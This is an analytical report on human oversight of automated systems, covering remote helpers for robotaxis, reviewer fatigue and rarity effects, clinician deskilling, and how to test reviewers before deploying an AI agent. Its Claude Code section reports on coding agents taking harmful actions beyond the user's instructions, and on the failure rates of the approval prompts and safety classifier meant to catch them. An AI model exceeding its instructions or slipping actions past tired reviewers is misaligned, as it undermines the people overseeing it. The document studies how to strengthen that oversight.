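In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their helpers. All seven refused to disclose how often helpers intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. They were more open about training. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, trains its helpers through coursework, shadowing, practice and skills assessments, and they work 12-hour shifts, according to Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The other companies gave similar details.

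| Company | How it checks its helpers | Delay it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Certification for each type of request; retraining every six months; sampled cases | Median of 150 ms one way from the US and 250 ms from abroad; "a matter of seconds" for a complete answer |
| Tesla | Simulated cases before live work; random audits | None |
| Aurora | Skills assessments; performance measures | None |
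| Zoox | Regular tests and audits | 333 ms at worst |

Of the four companies in the table, Waymo comes closest to telling outsiders how reliable its helpers are. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it measures how often helpers are correct and how long they take, and trains them on recordings of real events. It therefore seems to have the data to estimate fallback accuracy, but none of the four companies has published how often its helpers are wrong.

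Markey's office concentrates on latency, the time a signal takes to travel, and suggests that a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence might explain the school bus mistake. Neither explanation fits the known facts well. The helper was in Michigan, not at one of Waymo's overseas centres, and a delay of a fraction of a second matters little when a bus is standing still with its stop arms out. The office makes a stronger point when it questions the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice, since this car followed it. A car can reject a suggested path if a cyclist is in the way, but it is much harder for it to reject an answer to a question its software couldn't settle.

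The total response time also depends on how many cars need help at once. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 helpers on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Suppose each car asks one question an hour and each answer takes 20 seconds. Answering them all would take 60,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 17 helpers busy. If a power cut or a fault raised the average to six questions an hour, the work would require 100 helpers, and a queue would form even if each helper answered as quickly as before.

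Tesla also allows its helpers to drive remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour, as a last resort. The helper then faces the usual problems of a takeover and has to work from a video link. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports two crashes in Austin during remote driving. In one, a helper took over at the request of the employee in the car, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. ArenaEV, a trade site, counts a later crash in Houston as the third. These were low-speed collisions, and we can't calculate a crash rate without the number of remote drives. The public learned of the first two only when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions. Electrek (2026) says no other company had withheld such descriptions.

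### Stopping without a person

Companies that build driverless vehicles reply that safety shouldn't depend on how quickly a person responds. A Level 4 system has to handle its own failures and reach a safe stop without a driver. Aurora says that if a helper doesn't answer, its truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo and Zoox also say their cars can pull over without help.

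Building a vehicle that can always stop safely is a good way to deal with slow or missing responses. Its designer doesn't have to work out how long the slowest driver takes to respond, as the designer of a Level 3 car does. A lost connection is also usually just an inconvenience.

But stopping is not always possible or harmless. An airliner can't stop in flight. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars blocked streets and the company had to suspend its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A car may also need a person's guidance to find a safe place to stop, according to Markey's office. And a safe stop works only if the software detects the problem. Uber's software did not identify the danger until just over a second before the crash.

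A safe stop also doesn't protect against a wrong answer. The car in Austin had already stopped when the helper's wrong answer set it moving again. A company that relies on safe stops can worry less about how quickly its helpers respond, but it still has to measure their accuracy, especially on answers that allow a vehicle to proceed.

### Which AI agents can stop safely

An AI agent can safely stop and wait for a person if nothing gets worse while it waits and if it can undo half-finished work or safely leave it as it is. Whether these conditions hold depends more on the task than on how capable the agent is.

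| Task | What the agent can do if nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Changing a program's code | Leave the change in a separate copy, so that the working program stays as it was |
| Sending emails or payments | Keep them as drafts until a person approves them or a deadline arrives |
| Updating thousands of database records | Cancel the whole update, if the database can treat it as a single transaction |
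| Defending a network during an attack | Carry out a step agreed in advance, such as disconnecting the affected computer |

The first two tasks are the easiest, because the agent can prepare everything and leave only the final step for a person. The third is safe only if somebody has set up the database properly. An agent that stops halfway through an ordinary series of updates may leave some records changed and others not, which can be worse than finishing or never starting. In the fourth, waiting is harmful, so the organisation has to decide beforehand what the agent may do alone.

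The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol applies default answers when nobody replies, and these also have to be safe. A default of doing nothing, or of doing something easily reversed, works like a safe stop. But if the default is to delete files, a reviewer who doesn't reply in time has in effect approved the deletion.

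## How volume, rare errors and long reliance wear reviewers down

An AI agent that can safely stop and wait gives its reviewer time to think, but someone who has just approved 50 harmless requests may not use that time. People tire during a session. They also miss more bad cases when bad cases are rare, and over months they may lose the skills needed for tasks the machine now does. Each problem needs its own remedy, since a break helps a tired reviewer but not one who has forgotten how to do the job. The evidence is strongest for the effect of rarity and weakest for the loss of skill.

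### Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two modes.

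A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The automated check judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the counts for the two kinds of disagreement between the testers and the check, and the other counts can be calculated by subtraction.

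| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check stopped 89%. A human fallback matters most for the dangerous commands that the check allowed, and the testers caught only 6 of these 116 (5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%). They caught 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, so their errors were correlated with the check's. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

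Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the experiment can't separate it from other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. They had also seen a longer run of harmless prompts, which gave them more reason to expect another.

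Anthropic published these results while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. This may matter a great deal, because a real user knows what they asked for. In an earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Users are well placed to correct that mistake, but the testers lacked this advantage. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made the task easier.

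The experiment's published results don't include a false alarm rate for the testers or the check. In the earlier post, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work.

In real use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. As with medication alerts, that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they pay more attention to an occasional, substantial question. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

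Many users have stopped reviewing some or all commands. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. The human hit rate on individual commands in those sessions is zero because users aren't asked to approve them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work they were doing.

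### How escalating more can catch less

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Fatigue can also produce the opposite error. In the study that Mou and colleagues cite, the radiologists whose performance fell over the course of a morning raised more false alarms.

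An AI system affects its reviewer's fatigue because its escalation rule determines how many requests the reviewer gets. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for a coding agent. A program gives each of 125 actions a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until only 20% is left:

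reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests so far. If C is 25, reliability has fallen to 50% by the 50th request and reaches its floor at the 65th. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review, while a low one wears the reviewer out.

| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
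|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The formula shows when an extra request does harm. Suppose the request has a probability p of being dangerous, the reviewer currently catches a share r of dangerous requests, and n dangerous requests will arrive later, while reliability is still falling. Escalating the request catches p · r dangerous actions on average. It also tires the reviewer slightly, who then catches 0.02 · n fewer of the later dangerous requests on average. If p is 10%, r is 80% and n is 5, the gain is 0.08 and the loss is 0.10, so the system would be safer without the extra request.

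In this model, more escalation does harm only if the added requests are less dangerous than the ones already in the queue. If all requests were equally risky, each additional review would catch a little more. This is a reason to stop escalating the least risky actions rather than to escalate less across the board.

Turan states that these results come from a model, not from measurements of people. The harm from over-escalating follows directly from the assumption that the reviewer steadily tires. The simulated reviewer never recovers from fatigue and starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, a far higher share than in a normal day's work. The model explains how over-escalation could do harm, but an organisation can't use it to work out how many requests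 its staff can handle.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a program that accounts for fatigue by considering how many cases it has already sent to a person before sending another. It also keeps the person's total workload between two limits. The simulated people in the study improve as they warm up, then decline. One starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. On four collections of images, FALCON was more accurate than deferral rules that assume constant human accuracy. However, the experiments only simulated fatigue, and the researchers trained and tested FALCON on the same family of fatigue curves.

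### Why people miss rare cases

Even a fresh reviewer may miss bad cases because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues found it again in simulated baggage screening in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007).

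The effect also appears among professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

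Signal detection theory offers an explanation. A reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each case looks and stops it if the impression passes some cut-off. Good and bad cases overlap, so no cut-off is perfect. The standard measure of how well a reviewer can tell them apart, used for AI oversight by Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

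where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Consider a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who always chooses the cut-off that gives the fewest mistakes in total:

| Share of cases that are bad | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% | 93% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 99% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As bad cases become rare, a cautious cut-off produces many false alarms for each bad case caught, so a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible lets more cases through. People don't usually adjust this far, but Wolfe and colleagues also found in their 2007 experiments that rarity changed people's cut-off, not their ability to tell the cases apart.

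Minimising the total number of mistakes is the wrong goal when a missed bad case does much more damage than a false alarm. For example, if 1% of cases are bad and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off for flagging a case is the same as if half the cases were bad and both errors were equally bad. An organisation that judges reviewers by accuracy or speed therefore encourages them to miss the cases that matter most.

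Rarity doesn't always have this effect. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people became less willing to give the common answer when it was correct for most of the queue, perhaps because they got no feedback. Most research on the low-prevalence effect concerns searching images, which is a different task from reading a proposed command. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among harmless ones, but there was no comparison group that saw many, so it's unclear how much of their failure was due to rarity.

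### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Fatigue and the rarity of errors can affect a reviewer who still has all the necessary skills, but Bainbridge worried that the skills themselves fade. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off. They compared examinations without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, leaving out each centre's first 100 after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

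Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%) found at least one, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

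The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed over the same months. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Sánchez notes that seasonal variation and other changes in patient mix remain possible explanations. Sánchez's review found no other direct evidence of clinical deskilling. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, adds that a correction to the paper restored a variable left out of the original analysis.

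Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, accept that unaided detection fell but object to treating this as a reason to retreat from AI. They suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may give more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this reliance unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials.

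A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The figures show how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
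| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. The estimates are consistent with some loss, but not with one as large as the Polish study's, although the studies used different measures. The inexperienced doctors gained practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

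The results may be compatible, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill, so a change in attention is a plausible alternative explanation. The Polish arrangement is more relevant to a human fallback, because reviewers usually work alongside a machine and may have no time to recover when they have to manage without it at short notice.

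New staff may never acquire the skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites an experiment in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library gained little speed and were worse at reading and debugging code without help. Such people might perform well for years before anyone noticed that they couldn't check the AI's work.

### How much work people need to keep their skill

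Singh and colleagues model skill as something that grows when people work on cases and erodes when they don't. Bauer derives from this the smallest share of cases that people must work on to keep their skill constant. Let π be the share of cases on which the AI fails, φ the rate at which people learn from those failures, and γ the rate at which skill erodes without work. If people work on a share x of the cases, their skill holds steady as long as φ · π · x is at least γ · (1 − x). The smallest such share is

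x = γ / (φ · π + γ)

For radiology, Bauer sets π, the AI's failure rate, at 0.10, φ at 0.40 and γ at 0.45, which gives a share of 0.45 / 0.49, or 92%. For software development, with a failure rate of 30%, the share is 75%. A more reliable AI therefore requires more human work. If the radiology AI failed on 1% of cases instead of 10%, the share would rise to 99%.

This paradox depends on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. Radiologists presumably also learn something from a scan that the AI reads correctly, especially if they judge it themselves before finding out the answer. Bauer considers this possibility too. If a correct case teaches a fraction t of what a failure teaches, the formula becomes

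x = γ / (φ · (π + t · (1 − π)) + γ)

If t is one half, the share for radiology falls from 92% to 67%. If t is 1, it falls to 53%, and the AI's reliability no longer affects it. Nobody has measured t, and Bauer describes the other values as rough orders of magnitude. An organisation shouldn't treat 92% as a staffing target, and meeting it would cancel most of the benefit of automation anyway. The model's useful point is that a reliable machine gives people fewer chances to learn from its failures.

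Gan and Gan reach a related conclusion by simulating an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. A better automated checker raises the share of errors detected during normal operation from 86.8% to 99.3%. Because people's skill then adds so little, the organisation stops paying for routine practice, even after weighing the full cost of every error, including those during checker failures. When the checker fails, its staff detect 21.5% of errors at first, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weaker checker. These figures are also simulated, but they show why good results in normal operation are no evidence that the fallback works.

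### Remedies and the evidence for them

Sending reviewers fewer requests should reduce fatigue and make dangerous requests less rare, if the organisation removes the right ones. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. If a machine blocks nine of those and a person checks everything else, the person has to find one dangerous request among 9,991. If the machine instead sends the person those nine and the 100 harmless requests that look most suspicious, the person reads only 109 requests and has much more reason to pay attention, because about one in 12 is dangerous. The tenth dangerous request gets through without review, but a person who had to read 9,991 requests would probably have missed it anyway.

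Claude Code's auto mode partly addresses this problem. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval, so it involves the user when something seems to be wrong. But it then asks about individual commands again, the kind of review the testers did badly. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That makes sense for careful review of a few important changes, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on routine approvals.

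The case for workload limits rests mainly on the models by Turan and by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, and on the decline among Anthropic's testers. None of this identifies a safe number of requests. An organisation that sets a limit also needs a safe default for the requests above it.

Some direct evidence supports rotation. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance. Rotation is harder to arrange when the reviewer is the agent's user, because a colleague who takes over may not know what the user asked for. Breaks during a long task would be more practical, though Mackworth's simple watching task can't show how long they should be.

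In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues gave people brief spells of practice in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. This helped them keep a better cut-off when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. A company could give its reviewers a short exercise full of dangerous requests before each shift. Seeded cases could have a similar effect during ordinary work, if reviewers learn about the ones they miss.

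The evidence on preserving skill is thinner. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots that gives some support for regular practice. Recent flying practice predicted performance on a difficult manual approach better than total flight experience did. The study was observational, so the better pilots may have flown more, but it suggests long experience doesn't replace recent practice.

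Some regulators already require practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Seven eight-hour shifts are about 11% of full-time hours, far below the shares in Bauer's model. An organisation can't tell from either figure how much practice is enough, so it would have to test its own staff without AI periodically and adjust the amount.

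If an organisation keeps only the minimum capability it needs, retraining staff after a failure will come too late for the first decisions. In an example from Gan and Gan, staff lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to take effect. To stay above the required level until then, they must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37 times that level.

An organization also has to record how much practice its reviewers actually get. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later, a government audit found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

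## How to design a test of reviewers before deployment

No outside study can replace a test of an organisation's own reviewers on the cases its own AI system will escalate. Some organisations already run similar tests. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, a forensic laboratory in Houston slips mock evidence into its analysts' work, and makers of medical devices watch people use a new device before selling it.

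Their methods can be combined into a seven-step procedure. The example here is an imaginary AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices and escalates doubtful ones to a company's accounts staff.

### Step 1: State the task and the cost of each error

The organisation first writes down what the reviewer receives, which decisions they can make and how long they have. Here the reviewer can pay an invoice, refuse it or ask for more information. A bad case is an invoice the company doesn't owe. Missing one costs the company money, while a false alarm delays a payment and annoys the supplier.

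The organisation should also decide, before it has any results, how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Otherwise someone can pick the ratio that makes the reviewers look good. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration similarly asks manufacturers to define success on each task before testing. The test should also include rare tasks if a mistake could cause serious harm. For the accounts staff, one such task might be handling a request to change a supplier's bank details.

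### Step 2: Collect escalations in shadow mode

In shadow mode, an AI system processes real cases as they arrive, but its decisions have no effect. The accounts staff keep paying invoices as before, while the agent records what it would have done with each one, how confident it was and whether it would have escalated it. This deals with the selection effect because the test then uses the kind of case that reviewers will get.

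The agent should record an answer even when it would escalate, since step 5 needs one. The organisation has to save the information available at the time, so that a reviewer tested in June doesn't see a complaint that arrived after the original decision in May. If the developers later change the model or the escalation threshold, different cases will reach the reviewers, and the organisation will need to collect a new set of cases.

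Shadow mode works less well for long tasks. An agent that emails a supplier needs a reply before it can continue, and in shadow mode nobody replies. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta handles this for agents that talk to customers. Replaying an old conversation stops making sense once the new agent asks a different question, so a language model plays the customer. The model has to make every request the original customer made and no others. Luo and Gao don't assume that it behaves like a real customer, so escalations collected this way are weaker evidence than real ones.

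### Step 3: Fix the reference standard

The answers that count as correct can come from three sources.

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | The supplier confirms that it never sent the invoice | They arrive late, and may never arrive for cases that someone stopped |
| An independent panel | Three senior accountants with full records and plenty of time | The panel may share the reviewers' blind spots |
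| A distribution of judgements | Seven out of ten experts would refuse the invoice | There is no single right answer |

Outcomes are usually the best choice where they exist. The panel's members should decide separately, without seeing what the AI or the reviewers answered.

A reference standard can also be wrong. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a test sample that should have contained cocaine but no methamphetamine. The analyst reported both drugs and was right, because the staff who prepared the sample had contaminated it. An organisation should therefore investigate a mismatch before it blames the reviewer. It should also recheck a random sample of the answers that match the standard, because if it rechecks only the mismatches, every correction will raise the reviewers' score.

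Perfect agreement with the reference labels is also suspect. In Meta's audits, the human reviewers' labels eventually matched the reference labels every time. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect.

Where experts disagree, the organisation can give each answer partial credit equal to the share of experts who chose it. If 70% of a large panel would refuse an invoice, a reviewer who refuses it scores 0.7 and one who pays it scores 0.3. The maximum score on that case is therefore 0.7, and a randomly chosen panel member would average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A reviewer who averages 0.58 on such cases is doing as well as a typical expert, even though 58% would look poor as an ordinary accuracy score.

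### Step 4: Recreate the working conditions

FDA's guidance on human factors validation is the most detailed precedent for this step. Human factors validation tests whether ordinary users can operate a finished medical device without serious mistakes. Most of FDA's rules for these tests have an equivalent for testing reviewers.

| Rule for a medical device | Equivalent for reviewers |
|---|---|
| Recruit people who represent the real users, with at least 15 from each distinct group | Test night staff or contractors as separate groups if their work differs |
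| Don't use the manufacturer's employees unless all the users are employees | Don't test the engineers who built the agent |
| Use the final design | Use the final escalation screen, with the same documents and buttons |
| Give the training that real users will get, then wait before testing | Leave at least an hour, and sometimes days, for people to forget |
| Don't ask people to think aloud | Don't ask for explanations that the job won't require |

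The FDA also wants observers to record "close calls", in which a user makes a dangerous mistake but corrects it in time. A reviewer who clicks "pay" and cancels a second later has made the right final decision, but the screen may need a redesign. If a test reveals serious errors and the manufacturer proposes more training as the fix, it has to provide data showing that the training works.

The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026, but the consultancy Research Collective says the central process is unchanged. Separate guidance from May 2026 sets out which applications should include a validation test, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*.

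Unlike a test of reviewers, the FDA process is meant to find design flaws and their causes. The analysis is qualitative, so a device can pass without anyone estimating how often its users will make mistakes. An FDA test may also be much shorter. For a defibrillator sold to the public, FDA wants each person to use the device only once, because a real user won't get a second try. Reviewers will face one case after another, so their test should include full shifts with the usual interruptions. Testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment did worse after 50 prompts, which suggests that a short session could miss many mistakes.

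### Step 5: Compare people, the AI and the two together

The organisation needs three results for the same escalated cases: how often reviewers are right without the AI's output, how often they are right with it, and how often the AI would have been right alone. No reviewer should judge the same invoice twice, because they may remember it. The organisation can instead randomly divide both the reviewers and the invoices in half. One group sees the AI's output only for one half of the invoices, and the other group sees it only for the other half. Every invoice and every reviewer then contributes to both conditions, so a difference can't be due to easier cases or a more talented group. Half of each group should start with the AI's output and half without it, in case people improve with practice or get tired.

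Luo and Gao report a comparison of this kind, in which people and an AI judge assessed whether Meta's business agents had completed customers' tasks. A human reviewer and the AI judge answered separately. If they disagreed, a second reviewer saw both answers and the AI's reasoning, then decided. For one agent, the AI judge was right on 75.6% of conversations, people on 67.9% and the combination on 82.1%. For another, the AI judge and people were each right on 75.0%, and the combination on 81.7%.

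The combination looks better in both cases, but Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals, and the combination also had an extra person. The conversations were a sample of the agents' work, not cases that an AI had found difficult, so the figures may not apply to escalations.

The same project shows why the AI needs its own test. An AI judge had been in use for over a year when Meta's auditors first checked it against independent labels. It did no better than chance on one kind of failure. Nobody had noticed, because it worked alongside people and their combined results seemed acceptable.

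### Step 6: Plant seeded cases at a realistic rate

Real escalations may include very few bad cases, so the organisation adds some of its own to the test. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 2% of the work is defective. A natural sample of 100 items then contains two defects, and missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points.

The largest precedent is threat image projection. While a screener examines an X-ray of a real bag, the system sometimes adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife. The screener presses a button to report a threat and learns at once whether the system had added it. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without the added picture. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport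 over four years. The system added one of these pictures to 2.9% of bags.

The average hit rate rose over the four years to around 90%, which left little room to tell good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest pictures when the average gets that high. Their data also have no usable false alarm rate, because screeners stop many bags for other reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score.

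A seeded set needs good cases as well as bad ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes tests in Houston in which 89 of the 317 samples contained no alcohol. The others had one of five concentrations, the lowest being 0.08 g per 100 mL, the drink-driving limit in most US states. For invoices, the most useful good cases are honest invoices that look suspicious.

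The Houston Forensic Science Center aims to make mock cases about 5% of each section's work. Staff from a separate quality division invent suspects, fill in police forms and submit the evidence through the police property room. From 2015 to 2018, analysts completed 901 mock cases, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff.

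Keeping a test secret takes some organisation. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, blind testing requires case managers, who stand between the analysts and the people requesting tests. Houston also tells the police officer whose name is on a mock request in advance, in case an analyst calls with a question.

Seeded cases must not cause harm if a reviewer gets them wrong. Houston registers staff volunteers' fingerprints under fictitious names in a local database. It uses these prints only in mock property and nonviolent crimes, such as burglaries, because its examiners search prints from those crimes only in the local database. A company could have its payment system block every seeded invoice, even if the reviewer approves it, without showing anything unusual on the reviewer's screen.

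The rate of bad cases in the test matters because people miss a larger share of them when they are rare, as radiologists did with planted mammograms. Seeding, or planting known bad cases, makes them more common, which is one reason airports do it. If an organisation stops seeding after deployment, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of bad cases than they did in the test.

### Step 7: Record time, missing answers and effects

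For each escalation, the organisation should log when it arrived, when the reviewer opened it and when they decided. The FDA treats speed as a measure of success only if speed matters medically. By the same logic, a slow response should count as a failure only if it misses a deadline set in step 1. The logged times are still useful for planning how many staff to have on duty.

A test of reviewers needs a separate category for missing answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 mock cases in which Houston's examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to determine whether the same gun had fired them.

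| Correct answer | Comparisons | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 0 | 119 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 0 | 106 |

The examiners were right in all 304 comparisons that they decided, but those were only 57% of the total. The laboratory counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if the evidence justifies it, which is reasonable, because a damaged bullet may not carry enough information. It also chose difficult evidence on purpose, so the share of inconclusive answers may be lower in real cases. But an AI system that escalates a case needs someone to settle it. If reviewers can't settle 43% of cases, the organisation needs a plan for those, however accurate the other answers are. (Two examiners agreed on each conclusion, so the results describe pairs of examiners, not individuals.)

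The organisation also has to check that the reviewer's decision takes effect. Jarmak warns of reviews that record a rejection but still allow the software to carry out the action. A test should include seeded invoices that reviewers refuse, and others that nobody answers, so the organisation can check what the payment system does with each.

A test of the whole process can also find mistakes that happen when work passes from one person to the next. In one Houston case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprints from a drug packet. The analyst went ahead with the drug analysis, which made the fingerprint work impossible. The laboratory then added another check for such requests. A test of drug identification alone would have missed the problem.

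### Separating skill from caution

A reviewer can raise their hit rate simply by stopping more cases. In signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′), which is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), separates this kind of caution from the ability to tell good cases from bad. For a reviewer with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, the two z values are 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. A second measure, response bias, is

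bias = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Positive values mean the reviewer is reluctant to stop cases, and negative values mean they stop cases readily. Suppose three reviewers each handle 1,000 escalated invoices, 100 of them bad. The last two columns give the cost, with one false alarm counting as 1.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Bias | Cost if a miss is 5 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 20 times as bad |
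|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 190 | 490 |
| Ben | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.2 | 230 | 380 |
| Cal | 90% | 45% | 1.4 | −0.6 | 455 | 605 |

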